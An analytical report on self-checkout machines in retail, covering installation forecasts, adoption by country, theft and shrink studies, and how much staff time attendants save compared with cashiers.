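This figure is rough because it uses a ratio from other countries and is based on the value of sales, while the formula uses the number of items. Still, with s at about 0.25, American grocers could save at most about a quarter of their checkout staff time at a given volume of sales, even if the machines needed no attendants.

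### Installations against the industry's own forecasts

The number of self-checkout machines stores would buy has been easier for makers and their customers to predict than job losses. RBR has forecast that number almost every year, using its own counts.

Self-checkout machines spread slowly for two decades after the Kroger trial. RBR counted 92,600 worldwide at the end of 2008 (VARinsights, *Self-Checkout Terminals To Quadruple By 2014*, 2009). The count was above 130,000 at the end of 2010 (Retail Technology, 2011). It reached 191,000 in 2013 (Kiosk Marketplace, *Self-checkout scans the globe*, 2014) and 210,000 in 2014 (Kiosk Marketplace, *Self-checkout industry experiences growth, report says*, 2015).

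Purchases then sped up. Makers shipped a record 49,000 machines in 2016 (Retail Dive, 2017), more than 80,000 in 2018 (EuroShop.mag, 2019) and about 120,000 in 2019 (EuroShop.mag, *COVID-19 pandemic drives self-service technology*, 2020). According to the 2020 article, RBR expected the number in use to grow up to threefold by 2025. NCR (2020), the largest maker, gave the forecast as 1.2 million, which implies that stores had roughly 400,000 in 2019.

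Later press coverage of RBR's research gives shipments more often than machines in use, but shipments are enough to test the forecasts. Progressive Grocer's *Self-Checkout Installations Surged 25% in 2020* (2021) reports 175,000 shipments in 2020, and Retail Dive (2022) reports 200,000 in 2021. Shipments fell to 193,000 in 2022, which Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *RBR research flags major investment in self-checkout* (2023) attributes largely to Covid restrictions in China. They rose to 217,000 in 2023, according to *Refreshes and Rollouts Lead to a Record Year for Self-Checkout* from Datos Insights, which now owns RBR. Datos Insights also reports nearly 205,000 shipments in 2024 (*Retailers Invest in Self-checkout Solutions Despite Shrinkage Concerns*) and nearly 220,000 in 2025 (*Global Self-Checkout Shipments Return to Historic Highs*).

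The six years add up to about 1.21 million new machines, some of which replaced older ones. If stores had scrapped all 400,000 machines they had in 2019 and kept every new one, they would have had about 1.21 million at the end of 2025. If they had scrapped none, they would have had 1.61 million. The true number is probably between the two, although some stores also removed fairly new machines. The estimates below for 2022, 2024 and 2025 use the lower figure.

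| Forecast made | Machines expected | By | Count or estimate for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 430,000 | 2014 | 210,000 |
| 2011 | 325,000 | 2016 | fewer than 308,000 |
| 2014 | 325,000 | 2019 | about 400,000 |
| 2015 | 335,000 | 2020 | more than 400,000 |
| 2017 | more than 400,000 | 2022 | at least 570,000 |
| 2019 | 675,000 | 2024 | at least 990,000 |
| 2020 | 1.2 million | 2025 | at least 1.2 million |

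(The 2016 figure is a ceiling. Shipments in 2015 must have been below the 2016 record of 49,000, so stores can't have added more than 98,000 machines to the 210,000 they had in 2014.)

RBR first expected far too many self-checkout machines and then, for most of a decade, too few. In 2011 it forecast 325,000 machines by 2016. Its 2014 report forecast the same number for 2019, which was about a fifth too low. Its forecast of 1.2 million for 2025 was about right, or somewhat low.

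The forecasts seem to have been wrong because forecasters extended whatever growth they had just seen. Going from 92,600 machines to 430,000 in six years required growth of 29 percent a year, and the number had just grown by 28 percent in 2008. The 2015 forecast implied growth of 8 percent a year, soon after a year of 10 percent growth. Actual growth was steadier, at about 15 percent a year from 2008 to 2014 and about 14 percent from 2014 to 2019.

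One of RBR's forecasts was very accurate. Around 2012, it expected yearly self-checkout shipments to approach 60,000 by 2017. Shipments that year were about 62,500, if the 28 percent rise to 80,000 in 2018 is right.

Shipment counts differ slightly between reports. Progressive Grocer reported a 25 percent rise to 175,000 shipments in 2020, which implies about 140,000 in 2019, but the previous year's report gave 120,000. Datos Insights called 2025 the second-highest year on record, although its total is higher than the 2023 total it had called a record. RBR must have revised some earlier years. Revisions of this size are too small to make either the 2009 or the 2019 forecast a good one.

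RBR's forecast of self-checkout installations was wrong by a factor of two over five years, even though the product was already on sale and installations are the simplest step between the machine and its effect on jobs. An error in the number of installations also causes an error in any estimate of jobs that depends on it.

### Early countries, late countries and kinds of store

North America had 80 percent of the world's self-checkout machines at the end of 2008. In 2010, Western Europe received nearly half of all shipments, which Retail Technology attributed mainly to strong growth in the UK. In the years just after, the number of supermarket checkout assistants in England fell by a quarter. The timing suggests that the machines may have contributed to the decline, but does not prove it. By 2020, almost all UK grocery retailers offered some kind of self-checkout, according to *Digital Transformation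 in Grocery Retail* (Fejes, 2021), a master's thesis on why Germany had fallen behind.

Germany has the largest grocery market in the European Union, yet it had only 2,150 self-checkout machines in 2015 and 4,760 in 2019, about 1 percent of the world's total. Most of the 2019 machines were in Ikea furniture stores. The number reached 7,240 in 2021, 16,000 in 2023 and 38,650 in 2025.

Fejes gives three reasons for the delay. Grocers expected German customers to be too conservative, three in four managers lacked digital know-how, and profit margins of 1 to 3 percent were too low to risk a bad investment. Fejes notes that surveys have undermined the first reason. Low margins do not explain why Germany differed from the United States. Fejes puts margins in most other countries at 6 to 8 percent, but American food retailers, the earliest buyers, made only 2.1 percent in 2025, according to Markenson.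 Lack of know-how is the most plausible reason, and that kind of obstacle disappears once a few big chains have adopted self-checkout. A manager at the Hamburg Edeka group told stores+shops that the technology spreads faster as more retailers use it.

Explanations based on national character have also become less convincing in other countries. In 2009 RBR thought Japanese shoppers saw self-checkout as a drop in service, and that low wages and strong unions kept the machines out of Brazil. By 2018 a shortage of workers had led Japanese supermarkets to adopt a partial version, in which a cashier scans and the customer bags and pays. In 2024 manufacturers shipped record numbers of machines to Brazil.

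Supermarkets are still the main users of self-checkout. In Germany, 60 percent of the stores with machines sell food, 21 percent are drugstores and 8 percent are DIY stores. Food shops have almost 25,000 self-checkouts and about 220,000 staffed tills, so roughly one till in ten is a self-checkout, compared with one in 18 across retail. Small shops have less to gain. Fejes concluded from expert interviews that self-checkout suits only grocers with at least three checkout employees. That makes sense, since a shop with one cashier still needs one person to watch the machines.

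In 2024, shipments of self-checkout machines to the United States fell as large chains, including Target and Dollar General, cut back because of shrink (stock lost to theft, error or damage). Meanwhile, convenience chains such as Phillips 66 and Parker's Kitchen were installing the machines widely. Hardly any of the usage figures above cover petrol stations, which employ about a fifth of American cashiers, so FMI's figure of one third is not the national self-checkout share.

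### Why stores bought the machines

High wages encouraged stores to buy self-checkout machines. RBR attributed the lead of North America and western Europe in 2009 to high wages, and EuroShop.mag linked higher minimum wages in Canada and South Korea to more installations in 2018. In Australia, wages were about 9.5 percent of supermarket revenue around 2017, according to The Conversation, so even a modest saving on wages is large relative to a grocer's profit.

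Mark Baum of FMI said in Young's article that self-checkout machines cost $14,000 to $40,000 each and pay for themselves quickly. At those prices, four machines cost $56,000 to $160,000, a range that includes The Conversation's figure of about $125,000 for a typical installation. The median American cashier earns $32,880 a year, so to recover the purchase price over five years, a store would have to save about a third of one full-time cashier's pay each year with the cheapest machines, or about one cashier's full pay with the most expensive. Software, repairs and extra theft increase the savings needed, while the payroll taxes a store no longer owes reduce them.

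A supermarket can have a sound reason to buy four self-checkout machines even if it cuts only one job. The spread of the machines is therefore weak evidence of how many cashiers they replaced.

Prices have probably fallen as well, because a smaller share of new machines take cash. EuroShop.mag calls the cash units expensive and often high-maintenance. Machines that don't take cash made up a little over half of shipments in 2020 and 71 percent in 2024.

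Besides saving on wages, self-checkout saves space. RBR noted in 2009 that a store can fit more than twice as many self-checkouts as ordinary tills in the same area. Santiago Gallino, a Wharton professor who studies retail operations, told Knowledge at Wharton that retailers want "a combination of cutting labor and adding flexibility". The machines cover busy periods when a store would otherwise have to schedule extra cashiers.

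Managers more often mention the difficulty of finding staff. Turnover among American grocery employees was 48 percent in 2021, and Baum expected no early end to the "labor crisis". Frank Horst of the EHI said that staff shortages in particular had sped up the spread in Germany. If shortages are the main reason, many of the machines filled jobs that nobody had taken, without displacing anyone. But retailers would rather say that they can't find cashiers than that they don't want to pay for them. Shortages alone also don't explain recent American figures, which suggest that stores still wanted the machines after hiring became easier. The share of food retailers who reported trouble with recruitment and retention fell from 52 to 26 percent in 2025, according to Markenson. US purchases of machines recovered that year, which Datos Insights credited to better software for catching theft.

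The pandemic affected purchases of self-checkout machines less than many people assume. Shipments grew by 28 percent in 2018 and about 50 percent in 2019, before it began, then by 25 percent in 2020 and 11 percent in 2021. It may have had more effect on how often customers used the machines. Baker attributes self-checkout's rise from 18 to 30 percent of transactions partly to shoppers who wanted to avoid human contact, and the share did not fall back in 2022. But FMI's two figures are three years apart, and stores had bought many machines in 2019, so the share would probably have risen considerably without the pandemic.

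### Who uses self-checkout and who avoids it

The share of transactions that go through self-checkout doesn't show how many customers prefer it, because stores decide how many staffed tills to open. The University of Leicester's announcement describes self-checkout as customers' preferred way to pay because it handles 54 percent of transactions, but that figure includes any shopper who used a machine only to avoid a long queue at the one open staffed till. Finding out what shoppers prefer requires a survey, and most of the available surveys come from companies with something to sell.

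The most detailed survey is German. The pollster infas quo questioned 1,315 people in August 2025 for EURO Kartensysteme, the company behind the girocard, Germany's main debit card. *Selbst scannen, einpacken und bezahlen* (2025) reports that 67 percent use self-checkout where a store offers it, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Their main reasons were to avoid queues at the staffed tills (70 percent) and to pay quickly for fewer than ten items (69 percent). This use for small purchases fits the gap between transactions and sales in Hopkins's study.

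Speed was the top reason for using self-checkout in a survey of American consumers, according to Convenience Store News' *Consumers Rank Speed as Top Reason for Self-Checkout*. NCR Voyix, the largest maker of the machines, commissioned the survey in November 2024. The Illinois study found that cashiers are faster, but both findings can be true if shoppers count the time they spend queuing. A store can therefore raise its self-checkout share simply by closing staffed tills, and the share might fall if it opened more of them.

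In the German survey, 35 percent said they avoid self-checkout when buying wine, tobacco or other age-restricted goods, chiefly because they don't want to wait for an employee to approve the sale. More than half of users had needed such an approval. EURO Kartensysteme has an interest in this finding because its card can verify a customer's age at the machine, but the complaint is plausible. Young also cites a 2021 survey of 1,000 people by the technology company Raydiant, in which two thirds of shoppers had experienced a self-checkout failure.

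In the United States, 86 percent of adults have used self-checkout, according to a September 2024 Morning Consult study, and 53 percent of millennial and Gen Z shoppers prefer it to a traditional checkout, as Liederman (2025) reports in *Self-checkout leads in retail tech adoption*. The 86 percent includes people who have used it only once. The 53 percent is evidence of preference, but it comes from the age groups keenest on the technology.

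In Australia, 90 percent of shoppers aged 18 to 39 found self-checkout machines easy to use, compared with 50 percent of those over 60, according to The Conversation. The gap may be partly due to generation and partly due to age. If people keep the habits they formed when young, the self-checkout share will keep rising as today's under-40s grow older, even without new machines. If bigger family shops or failing eyesight send people back to the cashier, it will rise much less. A single survey can't separate the two effects, and the published figures don't follow the same shoppers over time.

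## What theft and scanning errors cost

When customers scan their own purchases, no employee checks that every item is on the bill, and some goods leave without payment. The larger these losses are, the more hours of wages the machines must save to be worth having.

### How goods leave without payment

The most common cause of loss is a missed scan. A shopper passes an item over the scanner with the barcode turned away, or drops it straight into a bag, and the machine records nothing. *Self-checkout in Retail* (Beck, 2018) found that some stores have switched off the weight check meant to catch this, and others let an extra item or two through.

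Shoppers can also enter the wrong product. They might weigh grapes but pick carrots from the menu and pay the price of carrots, or scan a barcode taken from something cheaper.

In a walkaway, the customer leaves without completing the payment. Some do it deliberately, while others think they have paid, because a contactless payment can fail without their noticing. According to ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem*, the failed payment may also look complete to staff and other customers, and on camera.

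Some scanning errors leave the bill right but make the store's stock records wrong. A shopper with four flavours of cat food may scan one tin four times. The computer then has the wrong count for every flavour, and the store may run out of one without reordering it. A shopper who accidentally scans the same tin twice pays too much.

### Why the losses are hard to measure

A retailer calculates shrink by subtracting the stock it counts from the stock its records show. Many stores count only once a year, and the count doesn't show whether a customer failed to scan a missing bottle of wine at self-checkout, a shoplifter hid it under a coat or an employee took it.

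Researchers therefore estimate these losses indirectly. They compare stores with and without self-checkout, but stores that get the machines may be busier or in higher-crime areas. Video of the tills shows items that pass the scanner unrecorded but misses goods left in the trolley. With scan-and-go, researchers can also check a customer's bags against the list of items the customer scanned, which gives the most direct measurement.

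### Checking the bags of scan-and-go shoppers

Beck and Hopkins (2017), in *Scan and rob!*, studied scan-and-go using a year of records from an unnamed retailer. The records covered 12 million shopping trips. Staff had audited just over 1 million of them, checking about six items in each. In an article for Loss Prevention Media, a trade publisher, Beck and Hopkins reported that customers had failed to scan 850,000 worth of the 21 million in goods that staff checked, in an undisclosed currency. They put the loss at 3.97 percent, compared with average shrink of 1.47 percent across the company. The loss was also higher than a typical European grocer's profit margin, which they put at about 3 percent in their full report, *Mobile Self Scanning Technologies*.

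Later data suggest that the 3.97 percent was about right, although it could be too high if staff checked the items they thought customers were most likely to have missed. For his 2018 study, Beck collected records of 140 million scan-and-go trips from five retailers. Staff had checked a few items in each of 17 million baskets and found errors in 2.88 percent of the baskets. A grocer that re-scanned every item for nearly 20,000 randomly chosen customers found errors in 43.4 percent of their baskets. After subtracting items that customers had scanned twice, Beck put the loss at up to 4.68 percent of scan-and-go sales.

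Large baskets go wrong more often. Beck estimated the chance of at least one error for baskets of different sizes, and his figures match a simple formula in which each item has a 2 percent chance of going wrong:

P(at least one error) = 1 − 0.98^n

The formula gives a 33 percent chance of at least one error in a basket of 20 items and an 87 percent chance in a basket of 100. In real audits, the share of baskets with errors rose less steeply with basket size. Staff found errors in 26 percent of baskets with fewer than 15 items, slightly more than the formula gives for 14, and in 68 percent of baskets with 57 or more, about what it gives for exactly 57. This suggests that errors cluster, with some shoppers making many and others hardly any.

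Only 2.8 percent of transactions at the five retailers used scan-and-go, so even a high loss rate had a limited effect on a store's total losses. Fixed self-checkout machines handle far more of the shopping.

### The 2018 study of fixed machines

Beck collected data on fixed machines for the same study, which ECR Retail Loss commissioned and the machine maker NCR helped to fund. He concluded that self-checkout adds to losses, which NCR presumably did not want to hear, so its funding is little reason to doubt him.

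In all four of Beck's comparisons, shrink was higher in stores with self-checkout machines than in stores without them, by 8 percent at a non-grocery chain and by at least 33 percent at three grocers. At one of the grocers, shrink was 52 percent higher in 740 stores whose machines had a weight check, and 147 percent higher in 32 stores whose machines had none. Beck could not establish that the groups of stores were otherwise alike, and he warned against averaging the results.

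His most quoted finding is that shrink was 31 percent higher where 55 to 60 percent of transactions went through fixed machines. The number needs some care. Two retailers supplied data on just over 2,000 stores, and Beck hid their actual loss rates behind an index. Stores with about a third of their transactions on machines scored 100, and those with the heaviest use scored 121. He read the 21 points as 21 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of sales, and divided them by the average shrink of grocers, 0.67 percent of sales:

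0.21 ÷ 0.67 = 0.31

But an index is usually a ratio, so a score of 121 would mean that shrink was 21 percent higher. Unless Beck built his index in an unusual way, 31 percent is too high. Either way, the comparison is with stores that already used self-checkout a good deal, not with stores that had no machines.

The video evidence is firmer. Two companies with self-checkout sales of €72 billion compared footage of the tills with the sales records. One used software, while the other had people watch every self-checkout transaction in 20 stores for a week. Unscanned items came to 0.44 percent of self-checkout sales, or 0.12 percent of all sales, since 27 percent of sales went through the machines. Both companies had switched off their weight checks, which probably raised these figures, but the figures leave out items entered as the wrong product and customers who left without paying.

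Beck's rule of thumb is that shrink rises by 1 basis point for every 1 percent of sales that goes through fixed machines, more than twice what the video showed. He based it on the other data, his interviews and his own experience, so it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

### What retailers believed in 2022

The next large study, Beck's *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022), asked 93 retailers in 25 countries for their opinions. These retailers accounted for about 13 percent of the world's retail sales. They estimated that self-checkout caused as much as 23 percent of their unexplained store losses, and that 48 percent of the self-checkout losses were malicious. Two thirds said the problem was growing.

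Most respondents worked in loss prevention, and Everseen, which sells camera software for catching missed scans, helped fund the study. Both had some interest in the problem appearing large. The survey shows what the industry believed, but only retailers that had measured their losses could know whether those beliefs were true.

### The 2026 study of 39 retailers

Hopkins's study has the most evidence. Using before-and-after data on eight grocers and 1,300 stores, it found that shrink rose 22 percent in a store's first year with self-checkout. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026), citing Hopkins, puts the rise at 0.26 percentage points of sales. Together, the two figures imply that shrink rose from about 1.2 percent of sales to about 1.4 percent.

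Hopkins also found that shrink was 33 percent higher in stores with machines than in stores without them, The Grocer reported. The 22 percent figure is the better estimate of the machines' effect because it compares the same stores before and after the machines arrived, while the 33 percent figure includes any differences that already existed between the two groups of stores. Even the 22 percent figure may include the effect of other changes in the same year, such as a general rise in shoplifting.

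Among British retailers, shrink was 1.96 percent of sales in stores with self-checkout machines and 1.35 percent in stores without them. Shrink was therefore 45 percent higher in the stores with machines. Everseen reports a 31 percent difference, which is the gap as a share of the larger figure.

The University of Leicester gives the frequency and average cost of each kind of loss, from which the cost per thousand self-checkout transactions follows.

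| Kind of loss | Per 1,000 transactions | Average cost | Cost per 1,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 10 to 48 | €2.50 | €25 to €120 |
| Wrong product chosen | about 2 | €1.50 | about €3 |
| Walkaway | much rarer than missed scans | €88 | €88 for each one |

The frequency of walkaways matters a lot because one costs as much as 35 missed scans. Everseen's figure is 90 walkaways for every 10,000 additional transactions. At €88 each, they would cost almost €800 per thousand transactions. That is hard to believe, because Hopkins estimates losses at the machines at 0.46 percent of their sales, or €92 per thousand transactions if the average purchase is an illustrative €20. Perhaps most of the 90 customers left the goods behind or came back to pay.

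ECR Retail Loss surveyed 18 retailers, some of which estimated that walkaways make up 20 to 30 percent of self-checkout losses. Assuming the same €20 purchase, that would be one walkaway in every 3,000 to 5,000 transactions. Several of the retailers admitted they had no reliable data.

### Why total losses are no higher than in 2018

Convenience Store reports another of Hopkins's findings, that retailers' total losses are no higher now than in 2018. This is compatible with the 22 percent rise, even though many more stores now have machines. The 22 percent compares a store with itself a year earlier, while the total covers every cause of loss in every store, so other losses can shrink while losses at the machines grow.

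Self-checkout's share of shrink seems to have grown without total shrink rising. Dremin, who writes a business newsletter, compares Hopkins's estimates for 2024 with Beck's from 2018. Losses at self-checkout were 0.44 percent of machine sales in the earlier study and 0.46 percent in the later one. But the machines handled more of the shopping, so these losses rose from 0.12 to 0.28 percent of all sales, and from under 10 percent to 28.5 percent of total shrink. These figures imply that total shrink was about 1.3 percent of sales in the earlier study and 1.0 percent in the later one. The two studies covered different retailers, so the fall may not be real, but the figures are consistent with a total that has not risen.

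The flat total is thin evidence for Convenience Store's view that the industry is learning to manage self-checkout. Losses per euro of machine sales did not fall, as they should have if retailers had got better at controlling the machines. The later estimate may include kinds of loss that the 2018 video missed, in which case there was some improvement.

Part of the explanation may lie outside self-checkout. SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study*, an article on a trade association's report sponsored by the security company Sensormatic, says shoplifting from American retailers declined in 2025. Closing staffed tills may also reduce losses, since cashiers make mistakes too and sometimes let friends through without scanning everything. Beck had no data on the size of that reduction.

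The 2026 study's estimate of how losses rise with self-checkout use does not fit the other figures. According to Everseen, every additional 1 percent of transactions that moves to self-checkout adds 0.030 to 0.048 percent to losses. If those percentages are shares of store sales, as Dremin interprets them, a store with 54 percent of its transactions at self-checkout would lose an extra 1.6 to 2.6 percent of sales, at least six times the measured 0.26 percent. The estimate probably comes from comparing stores that differ in other ways, so a forecaster shouldn't use it to calculate how much self-checkout will add to a store's losses.

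### Theft or mistake

In Hopkins's study, retailers' estimates of the share of missed scans that were malicious ran from 6 percent to 80 percent. Some of that range may reflect real differences between stores, but most of it probably arises because retailers have to guess at shoppers' motives. Forgetting to scan a tin looks the same on video as stealing it. Beck and Hopkins describe a "self-scan defence", in which a shopper caught with unscanned goods blames the barcode, the machine or their own clumsiness. The retailers they studied almost never took action against such shoppers, so it was rarely established which of them had stolen.

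Scan-and-go audits at three retailers can narrow the range a little. Of the errors, 77 percent were missed items and 23 percent were items scanned twice, which shoppers don't do on purpose. If honest shoppers forget an item at least as often as they scan one twice, then at least 23 of every 77 missed items were accidents, and theft accounts for at most 54 of the 77, or 70 percent. So a theft share of 80 percent looks too high, at least for scan-and-go at those retailers.

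The items shoppers fail to scan also suggest mistakes rather than theft. A British grocer gave Beck a list of 486,000 items that its scan-and-go customers had failed to scan in a year. They were worth just over €1.2 million, or about €2.50 each, the same as the average missed scan in Hopkins's study. Reusable carrier bags topped the list, followed by loose bananas and semi-skimmed milk. A thief would presumably choose something more expensive, although a shopper who occasionally skips an item out of irritation might well skip the bag.

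Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss blames most of the loss on "ordinary people making everyday mistakes". He may be right. The usual evidence is that most shoppers correct a missed scan when a screen prompts them to, but that doesn't rule out theft, because a thief who saw the prompt would scan the item too.

### Prompts, gates and cameras

Stores can reduce these losses without knowing shoppers' motives. When a screen asks customers to check or re-scan an item, more than 80 percent correct the error themselves. In the same study, however, technology that identifies missed scans reduced total losses by only 9 percent, and monitors that show customers a video of themselves reduced them by 12 percent. The prompt appears only when the system detects a missed item, and a system that tracks the scanner does not stop customers from leaving without paying.

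Exit gates, which open when the customer scans a receipt, had the biggest reported effect. One retailer that installed them had 28 percent fewer walkaways, and its store losses fell by 30 to 40 basis points over 12 months. That is more than the 26 basis points self-checkout adds to losses on average, so fewer walkaways can't explain the whole drop. The gates may also have stopped shoplifters who never went to a till, or the retailer may have tried them first in its worst stores, where losses would probably have fallen anyway.

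According to Everseen, better training for the employees who watch the machines reduced shrink by 23 basis points. Combined with the effect of the gates, this would bring a store's losses below what they were before it installed self-checkout. But these results come from individual retailers that chose to share them, so a forecaster should expect less from a typical store.

Retailers in the 2022 survey rated weight checks, the oldest safeguard, the most effective measure for fixed machines. But false alarms take up attendants' time, and the two companies in Beck's video study had switched the checks off mainly to reduce alerts. Shoppers may also adapt to the newer measures, and some retailers expect more people to switch barcodes, stack products so that one hides another, or make a payment fail on purpose.

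### Figures from companies with something to sell

The highest widely quoted estimate came from Grabango, a California company that sells technology for checkout-free stores. CSP Daily News' *Theft With Self-Checkout Amounts to 3.5% of Sales* reports that Grabango analysed nearly 5,000 transactions and found losses of 3.5 percent of sales at self-checkout, compared with 0.21 percent at staffed tills. The self-checkout figure is almost eight times what Beck and Hopkins found.

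Grabango's own numbers are a reason to doubt its estimate. It found a loss in 6.7 percent of self-checkout transactions. For those losses to total 3.5 percent of sales, the shoppers involved must have left about half of their goods unpaid for, unless they had unusually big baskets. At staffed tills, 0.32 percent of transactions had a loss, which is fewer than 16 in a sample of under 5,000, so the claim that self-checkout loses more than 16 times as much as a cashier depends on very few transactions.

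Grabango calculated that self-checkout costs American food retailers more than $10 billion a year in lost profit. It multiplied its 3.5 percent loss rate by self-checkout's 30 percent share of transactions, but it should have used the share of sales, which is probably nearer a quarter. It also counted the full shelf price of the goods as profit.

Unlike Grabango, Everseen sells software to stores that keep their self-checkouts, so it benefits if people think the losses are large but fixable. It says its product adds an average of $88,000 a year to a store's profits, though it says the average leans towards its largest grocery customers.

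### How many hours the machines must save

The 0.26 percentage points can be turned into hours of work. Take a supermarket with sales of $30 million a year, an illustrative figure, and the median American cashier's wage of $15.81 an hour:

0.0026 × $30,000,000 = $78,000 a year

$78,000 ÷ ($15.81 × 52) = 95 hours a week

The store must save about 95 cashier hours a week, more than two full-time jobs, just to pay for the extra missing goods. Beck's rule of thumb gives nearly the same result. It implies that a store with 25 percent of its sales on fixed machines would lose an extra 0.25 percent of sales, as Fuels Market News reported in 2018.

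The loss is smaller if measured by what the store paid for the goods. If the store pays 70 cents for every dollar of goods on the shelf (again an illustrative figure), the loss is $54,600 and the break-even falls to 66 hours a week. Payroll taxes and benefits lower the break-even further, because they make each hour saved worth more than the wage. Buying the machines raises it. Four machines cost $56,000 to $160,000 in total, which over five years equals the wages for 14 to 39 hours a week, before software and repairs.

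Losses vary so much between stores that the average hides most of the important differences. The table applies Hopkins's average, and the gaps in losses between stores with and without machines in Beck's study, to the same $30 million store. It values goods at shelf prices and excludes machine costs.

| Case | Added loss, % of sales | Cost per year | Cashier hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-grocery chain, 2018 | 0.06 | $18,000 | 22 |
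| Grocer with the smallest gap, 2018 | 0.13 | $39,000 | 47 |
| Average first-year rise, 2026 | 0.26 | $78,000 | 95 |
| Grocer whose shrink was 90% higher, 2018 | 0.60 | $180,000 | 219 |

The non-grocery chain had at most four machines in a store, with an employee watching them closely. A store at the other end of the range needs to save ten times as many hours from the same technology. Differences like these help explain why Dollar General removed machines from its stores while other chains were still buying them.

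Whether a store can save 95 hours a week depends on how much checkout work it had before it installed the machines. If 41 percent of sales go through the machines, as in Hopkins's sample, the store must have used at least 230 cashier hours a week to save 95, even if the machines need no attendants. If attendants spend half as much time per item as cashiers do, it must have used about 460.

Stores can also use some of the saved hours to prevent losses. An extra full-time attendant costs about $32,900 a year in wages, or 0.11 percent of the example store's sales. Hiring one pays for itself if it cuts shrink by more than that, which is less than half of the average rise in shrink.

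## How much staff time self-checkout saves

A supermarket that installs self-checkout loses more goods, so the machines must save dozens of cashier hours a week to pay for themselves. The time saved is the cashier time the machines replace minus the attendant time they require. No national statistics record either amount, so the evidence comes from surveys of attendants, interviews with cashiers and managers, and a few comparisons between stores.

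### What attendants do

Attendants mostly deal with interruptions. Beck surveyed 6,170 people who supervise the machines at nine large retailers in the United States, Australia and Europe for ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022). They reported handling age checks, security tags and weight alerts many times an hour. Unreadable barcodes, failed payments and loose goods that customers couldn't find on the menu were also regular problems. About a third of the attendants said violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly. Half the answers came from one retailer, so the survey may mostly describe that company.

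Machines also break down. In *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, Andrews quotes a supermarket manager who had about one machine out of order every day. Andrews also cites a 2006 study in which customers needed help one time in three.

Some of an attendant's work existed before self-checkout, since cashiers also check ages and remove tags. But a cashier who scans the goods doesn't have to clear weight alerts or watch for walkaways. Economists call work a complement to a machine if using the machine increases the need for that work. An attendant's work is a complement to self-checkout because more purchases there bring more alerts.

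Attending self-checkout also feels different from cashiering. For *Pseudo-Automation* (2025), Moradi, Levy and Cheyre interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states who had worked at both staffed tills and self-checkout. At staffed tills they followed a routine and served one customer at a time, but at self-checkout several customers needed them at once and nearly every conversation began with a problem. One grocery cashier said that thieves exploit this by working in pairs, with one deliberately setting off an alert so that the attendant has to turn away from the other.

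Many of the cashiers felt that watching for theft made them their customers' adversaries. Some responded by blaming the machine. Others gave so much help that the customer might not notice the cashier was also checking the bags.

Attendants also spend time waiting. A cashier in rural Pennsylvania, where many customers were older and avoided the machines, found the work boring most of the time and stressful when it got busy. Another played games on his phone when the manager was away. The store pays for these lulls, so they should be counted as attendant time.

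### How many machines one person can watch

How much a store saves depends on a/c, the ratio of attendant time to cashier time per item. For an attendant with n machines that each handle a fraction r of a cashier's items per hour, it is

a/c = 1 ÷ (n × r)

ECR Retail Loss provides figures for n. Most of the attendants (59 percent) usually worked alone. Of those who did, 28 percent watched up to four machines, 34 percent watched five or six, and 38 percent watched seven or more. r is a guess, but it must be well below 1 because shoppers scan more slowly than cashiers and machines stand idle at quiet times.

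| Machines per attendant | a/c if a machine handles two thirds of a cashier's items | a/c if it handles one third |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

It is therefore fairly optimistic to assume that attendants spend a quarter as much time as cashiers would on the same sales. One person would have to watch six machines, each two thirds as productive as a cashier.

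A store can lower the ratio by giving each attendant more machines, but the work suffers. In the survey, 63 percent of attendants said they could not monitor all their machines, or could do so only when it was quiet. The share who could monitor them all was 47 percent among attendants with up to four machines and 26 percent among those with nine or more. Attendants have an interest in a lighter load, but their answers fit the evidence that better-trained attendants reduce shrink. Attendants with more machines also reported more abuse.

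Retailers also seem to have cut back on training. In a similar survey in 2011, two thirds of attendants said they had received at least a day of training. By 2022, only 28 percent of those who had received any training had received at least a full day.

### What happens to the saved hours

Andrews gives the fullest account of what one company did with the time self-checkout saved. He interviewed the president of the local union and fifteen managers at seven stores of a supermarket chain in the north-eastern United States. He also studied BLS employment figures.

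The managers said self-checkout had not reduced staffing. One, who ran the checkouts when the machines arrived, said she scheduled as many hours as before "or even more". Another said he would hire twenty cashiers the next day if he could find them. The union contract barred the chain from taking anyone off the payroll because of the machines.

But a third manager explained how the savings came about anyway. His instructions were to reduce total hours through turnover, without cutting any current employee's hours. When a cashier who worked twenty hours a week left, he might not hire a replacement. The twenty hours disappeared, he said, "but it didn't hurt anybody", although it did remove a job that someone else would have taken.

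The chain's policy also limited the savings. Head office wanted no more than 17 or 18 percent of sales to go through the machines, to keep staff in contact with customers. If s is 0.17 and attendants need between a quarter and a half of a cashier's time per item, the store saves 9 to 13 percent of its checkout hours. Managers could easily miss a reduction that small amid ordinary changes in sales and staffing, so their impressions are poor evidence that there was no cut.

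Andrews's national figures do not establish whether self-checkout saves staff time. Employment in grocery stores fell in 2000–2004 and 2008–2010 and then recovered. He attributes the falls to recessions, reasoning that the decline would have continued if self-checkout were cutting labour. But the figures include bakers, butchers and shelf stockers, so cashier jobs could have fallen while others grew. Rising sales could also have added enough work to offset any staff time saved at the tills.

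The cashiers whom Moradi and colleagues interviewed described several other outcomes:

- **An unfilled vacancy.** The manager of a small shop on a military base had asked to replace a third employee, who had retired. The general manager had a self-checkout installed and joked that it was the third employee.
- **A smaller budget that nobody noticed.** A health-food chain cut its budget for checkout staff, but one of its stores had never found enough people to spend the old one.
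- **Other work in the shop.** At a petrol station that also served food, the machines gave a cashier more time to make drinks and stock shelves.

Moradi and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show what happened to people who lost their jobs or left, because only two of the 22 people in it had stopped working as cashiers.

None of these accounts measures how much of the saved time retailers move to stocking shelves or picking online orders, or how much they cut from paid hours. Because cashiers may also stock shelves and pick orders, their hours can shift from the till to those tasks without a change in occupation.

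### Do the machines leave stores short of staff?

In *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, Eom and Schneider (2024) asked 14,778 workers at large American retail and food-service companies how often their workplace had too few people to get all the work done. In stores with self-checkout, 29 percent answered "always", compared with 23 percent in stores without it. The gap remained after they adjusted for the workers' age, education, pay, union coverage and other characteristics.

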